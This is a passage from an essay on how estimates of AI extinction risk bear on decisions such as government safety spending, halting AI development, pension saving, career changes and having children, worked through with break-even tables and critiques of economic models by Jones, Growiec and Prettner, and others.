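| Reduction in risk | Worth up to | $20 million | $10 billion | $400 billion | $3.1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
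| 0.1 points | $3.4 trillion | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 0.01 points | $340 billion | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 0.001 points | $34 billion | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 0.0001 points | $3.4 billion | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These figures assume an immediate benefit. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the higher of the two rates that American agencies have to use, a benefit ten years away is worth about half as much, so the $3.1 trillion measure would fail in every row.

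Shulman and Thornley make this calculation more cautiously for their $400 billion programme. They assume that it cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, that the catastrophe would kill five people in nine, and that a life is worth only $7 million. Even with the 7% discount rate, the benefit to Americans is $646 billion. With assumptions they find more reasonable, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

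Their weakest assumption is how much the programme would reduce the risk. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and suggest that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar but don't have room to defend it in detail. An official who relies on it is guessing how much risk a programme would remove instead of guessing the total risk.

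The total still matters in one way, because no measure can remove more risk than there is. This table shows what share of the total risk a measure would have to remove to break even:

| Total risk | $10 billion measure | $3.1 trillion measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 part in 34,000 | 0.9% |
| 3% | 1 part in 10,000 | 3% |
| 0.38% | 1 part in 1,300 | 24% |
| 0.01% | 1 part in 34 | Impossible |
| 1 in a million | Impossible | Impossible |

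The second and third rows use the median probabilities of extinction by 2100 that AI experts and superforecasters, respectively, gave in the 2022 tournament. Someone who thinks a decade of safety research would remove a thousandth of the risk should pay for it at either probability. The disagreement matters much more for the larger measure, which costs $3.1 trillion. To justify that spending, it would have to remove 3% of the risk at the experts' median but 24% at the superforecasters', and a 3% reduction is far easier to believe.

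### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, tries to calculate the best amount. In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of the next decade. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. The best yearly spending then depends heavily on the risk:

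| Risk over the decade | Best spending each year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. He compares this with the nearly 4% of GDP that the United States lost during Covid, which had a death rate of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

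The percentages in the table are too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. It would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, and at the $7.5 million that Jones assigns to a life ten years from now, that reduction is worth only about $25,000. The percentages are too high because his formula counts ten years of safety spending but only one year of lost consumption. If it counted the loss for all ten years, the best amount to spend at a 1% risk would be zero, and spending would be worthwhile only if the risk were above about 2.4%.

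Jones's simpler argument still holds after this correction. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk completely would be worth $100,000 a person, or about 12% of GDP a year for a decade. But he assumes that money buys very little safety. In his formula, the first $10 billion would remove about 1/9,000 of the risk. If the total risk is 1%, that spending would need to remove 1/3,400 of it to break even, which it would do if research on a neglected problem is three times as effective as Jones assumes. Nobody has measured how effective such research is, and this matters as much as the probability of catastrophe.

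Governments don't seem to value protection against extinction as highly as Jones does. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimates that about $3 billion of US spending on asteroid defence cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the country's population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. That is about 4,000 lives saved on average, at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of Jones's figure. She says her estimate of the reduction is rough, and low spending in the past doesn't show that low spending is right. One country's spending also protects everyone else, so each government has a reason to let others pay.

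### How much risk to accept for growth

Besides spending on safety, a government could ban a dangerous technology. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks when people should accept a risk of extinction in return for faster growth. In his simplest example, AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year. He values a year of an average American's life at about six times what that person consumes in a year. An extinction risk of 1% a year is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, while a risk of 2% is as bad as losing about 12%, which is more.

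Jones made up two figures for the annual risk of extinction from AI, 1% and 2%, to show how sensitive the answer is to that risk. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, then at 1% people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. At 2%, they should stop at once. The answer changes at 1.67%, and no forecaster can reliably tell 1.5% from 2%.

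Growiec and Prettner study a similar choice. In their version, AI takes over the main decisions in the economy and then either kills everyone immediately or makes consumption grow by up to 40% a year forever. They calculate the highest probability of extinction that a government acting for everyone's benefit would accept.

Both models depend on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, so enough wealth can make up for almost any risk. If *γ* is above 1, there is a limit to how much money can improve people's lives, and even infinite wealth can't make up for a large risk of death. The table shows the highest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting. Jones assumes growth of 10% a year, and the figures from Growiec and Prettner assume 30%, with future welfare discounted at 3% a year.

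| *γ* | Jones, faster growth only | Jones, death rate also halves | Growiec and Prettner | Their formula, with a higher cost of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 for Jones) | 35% | 57% | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | | | 0.28% | 6% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | | |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a *γ* above 1, which fits most studies of how individuals behave, and they emphasise the 0.28%. That figure depends on an assumption, implied by their results, that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they need to stay alive, as if survival cost about a dollar a year. People that rich have almost nothing to gain from more money, so hardly any risk is worth taking. The last column uses 100 times instead, which raises the limit at a *γ* of 1.5 from 0.28% to about 6%.

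Their limits also apply only if AI takes over. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of a takeover thinks a takeover would have a 5% chance of causing extinction. She should compare the 5% with the table, not the 1%.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, at a *γ* of 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of extinction at the takeover. But consumption in this example grows by 30% a year, so even after that sacrifice it would return to its original level in about seven years. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They may be right, but the sacrifice that a very rich society would make is poor evidence of how much to spend this year.

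Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than extra money does. When Jones assumes that AI halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk at a *γ* of 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. Giving more weight to future generations can raise it further, to over 90% in one example, because they would live longer too. However, Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. The many people who think extinction is worse should accept less risk. A forum post that extends his model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, also finds a weaker case for accepting high risks once it allows for economic growth without advanced AI.

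Even an official who knew that the risk was exactly 5% could not decide whether to accept it from that number alone. According to the table, she should accept it if *γ* is 1, and reject it if *γ* is 3 unless AI also makes people live much longer. People's values and the benefits they expect from AI can matter more than the difference between two panels' forecasts.

### Cheap precautions and a halt

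The National Science Foundation's $20 million in grants would break even if they cut the risk of AI catastrophe by six parts in a billion. The grants, like the incident reporting and whistleblower protection that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, make sense whether an official puts the risk at 0.1% or 20%.

Deciding whether to halt AI development requires a more precise estimate of the risk. Suppose that during a ten-year halt, American output falls another percentage point each year below what it would otherwise have been. The lost output would come to about $17 trillion, and the halt would have to cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points to justify that loss. But suppose that AI would have halved the death rate during those years, as in Jones's example. Then the halt would lead to the deaths of about 5% of Americans, and it would have to cut the risk by more than 5 percentage points to save more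 lives than were lost.

The case for a halt depends heavily on whether the risk is 2% or 10%. A halt that removed nine tenths of Hubinger's 10% would pass both tests. LEAP's experts give a 2% chance by 2050 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Removing nine tenths of that risk would reduce each person's chance of dying by 0.18 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on how many people the catastrophe killed, so the halt would fail the second test and might fail the first. A halt that only postponed the danger would be worth even less.

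Many policies fall between these extremes. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. For instance, a rule requiring companies to test their models for an extra three months may cost little to administer, but it delays any cures those models would have helped to find. An official who counts only the administrative cost will wrongly conclude that the rule is worthwhile at almost any estimate of the risk.

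### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the reward for belief would be infinite. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in some arguments about AI. In those arguments, extinction would prevent the lives of everyone who might otherwise be born, a loss so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs every other problem.

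Suppose an official counts 100 trillion future people and values each life at $10 million. A measure that cut the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then be worth $1 billion. Nobody could verify so small an effect, so she could justify almost any measure.

Shulman and Thornley agree that this argument would justify too much. A government that followed it would have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and would soon be voted out. They count only deaths, valued in the ordinary way, and about 80% of the years of life their programme would save belong to Americans alive now. Leaving out future people keeps the stakes very large but limits what they can justify. Cutting the risk by one in a trillion is then worth only $3,400 to the United States.

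Counting only present lives answers the part of the objection about infinite or astronomical values. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that a 1% risk to billions of living people is enough to justify drastic measures, including a halt to AI development. A great deal therefore depends on whether anyone has grounds for the 1%, and counting only present lives doesn't help settle that.

It also leaves a smaller version of the wager. By the same arithmetic, spending $34 million to prepare for an alien landing would be worthwhile if it cut everyone's chance of death by one in 100 million. An official could think of a thousand other dangers that are just as speculative, and preparing for all of them would cost $34 billion. She needs some reason to believe that each measure would reduce the danger rather than increase it. Preparing for aliens seems about as likely to provoke an attack as to prevent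 one, so the two effects cancel out. It is easier to find such a reason for research on controlling AI, because researchers can already test their methods on existing models.

An official can judge some measures without a forecast of extinction by counting only the smaller disasters they make less likely. Shulman and Thornley do this for pandemics. The world has had about one pandemic as bad as Covid per century, and Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year. Similarly, an AI safety rule that cut the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point would be worth $1 billion. This method works only for measures that help against ordinary accidents, so it can't justify a programme aimed solely at superintelligence.

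### Whether the numbers have changed official decisions

Officials have occasionally used probabilities of AI catastrophe, but it is hard to find a decision that one of them changed. When Lina Khan called her own estimate of 15% optimistic, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they would reserve that word for a figure about a thousand times lower. They don't report any decision by her agency that depended on her estimate. To use the number, she would have had to ask what her agency could do about the risk. Even someone who puts the risk at 0.015%, a thousandth of Khan's figure, should support a $10 billion programme that removes 2% of that risk.

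In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress required the Department of Homeland Security to assess threats to human civilisation, including those from emerging technologies. But assessing a risk doesn't commit the government to act once the risk passes a certain level. Abaluck's plan for regulators to step in on the basis of AI forecasters' estimates would bring the government closer to such a commitment, but it is still only a proposal.

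Recent American budgets suggest that the size of a probability has had little influence on spending. NASA puts the chance of an asteroid strike that might end civilisation at about 1 in 700,000 a year. LEAP's experts give AI a 0.3% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2030, which is hundreds of times higher per year. Yet Chevalier reports that, as of September 2025, Congress and the president had kept the money for asteroid defence in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

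This may be rational. In 2022, NASA deliberately hit an asteroid with a spacecraft and changed its path, so it can show Congress what the money buys. Nobody can yet do the same for protection against a superintelligence. Chevalier suggests other explanations, including that voters find it hard to judge whether spending is adequate when the probability is so uncertain.

In nuclear policy, a number may have mattered more. The estimate Blinken cited was about the effect of one decision, whether to send Ukraine long-range weapons, so it was far easier to use than a p(doom).

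### Saving for a pension

An individual can't do much about the total risk, but she may want to plan around it. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1.05% a year. At that rate, humanity would have a 73% chance of surviving 30 years.

For a saver, this is like earning about one percentage point less interest. Suppose a 35-year-old expects to work for 30 years and then live for 20 more. For simplicity, assume she earns no interest, faces no other risk of death, and gets the same benefit from each doubling of her spending. If she ignored AI, she would spread her pay evenly over the 50 years and save 40% of it.

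| Her forecast of extinction | Chance of reaching retirement | Share of pay to save |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | 100% | 40% |
| 10% in the first decade, none afterwards | 90% | Just under 40% |
| 10% in every decade | 73% | 34% |
| 10% by the end of 2030, and the same yearly risk afterwards | 48% | 26% |

The last row shows what happens if she mistakenly takes Hubinger's deadline to be 2030, as Shendruk did. Fitting the 10% into a little over four years more than doubles the yearly risk, to about 2.4%, and this error changes her savings plan more than Hubinger's actual forecast does.

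If all the danger from AI falls in the next decade, it barely affects how much a worker 30 years from retirement should save. If she survives those ten years, she will still have 20 years of work and 20 years of retirement ahead, so the risk makes both less likely by the same amount. She therefore needs to know when the danger is likely to come as well as how large it is.

AI could also change whether and when she needs her savings. She may not need them if AI makes everyone rich, but she may need them much sooner if she loses her job to it at 50. A forecast of extinction doesn't give the probability of either outcome.

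Saving nothing would also be a worse mistake than saving too much. If she saves too much and the world ends, she will have missed some holidays and dinners, but if she saves nothing and the world survives, she will be 65 with no pension and no time to build one up. She can reduce her contributions slightly this year and raise them again later, but she can't easily make up for 30 years without saving.

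### Choosing a career

In the summer of 2026, just after receiving a Fields Medal, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would give up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains that Tsimerman was very worried about extinction and also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing. Because he therefore thought he had less to lose by leaving, his decision depended less on how worried he was about extinction.

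Tsimerman then set up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers agreed, although he was not an expert and was less worried than Tsimerman. He didn't know how worried he ought to be, and with so much at stake, he wanted more people to think seriously about the risk. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he wrote, that would save over eight million lives on average.

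The figure of 8 million lives is correct if the reduction is 0.1 percentage points. If mathematicians removed a thousandth of a 10% risk, the reduction would be only 0.01 points, or about 800,000 lives. Both figures are totals for all the mathematicians together, so if a thousand of them changed careers, the average contribution would be 8,000 lives in the first case and 800 in the second.

A mathematician deciding whether to follow Tsimerman should therefore spend less time on whether the risk is 5% or 10% than on whether she would be good at the work, whether someone else would do it anyway, and whether mathematics can help at all. The difference between 5% and 10% changes the result by a factor of two, but her contribution could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller than the average, or zero. Tsimerman thinks a treaty to slow down AI would probably do far more for safety than better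 theory, at least in the short term.

A person can also learn more before committing. Gowers joined a panel and began reading while keeping his job, and he could easily resign from the panel. A student could spend a summer on safety research before choosing a doctorate. Leaving a permanent post is harder to reverse, so someone considering it has more reason to test her assumptions first, including her estimate of the risk.

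Gowers admits he avoided the subject because he feared what he might feel obliged to do. He wondered whether he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years and made no great effort to prevent it. Someone who thinks this way needs to know roughly how serious the risk is, but a more precise forecast is unlikely to change what they do.

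### Having children

The forecasts differ enough to matter to people deciding whether to have a child. If the yearly risk stays constant, Hubinger's 10% per decade implies that a baby born now has an 83% chance of reaching 18, leaving aside other causes of death. The 30% in five years that Gowers mentions implies only a 28% chance. The median forecast of LEAP's experts implies at least a 98% chance that the child would not die in an AI catastrophe before 2050.

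Even an exact probability would not settle whether to have a child. Two people who both accept the 83% figure can disagree about whether a short, happy life is worth starting, or whether it is fair to bring a child into that much danger. Some would-be parents may think a child would leave them less time to work on reducing the risk, while others may find that being a parent gives them a stronger reason to try.

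Having a child is irreversible, but waiting for better evidence about AI could be too, depending on a couple's age. A couple aged 28 could wait three years to see whether AI companies have learned to control their systems, but a couple aged 41 may no longer be able to have a child by then.
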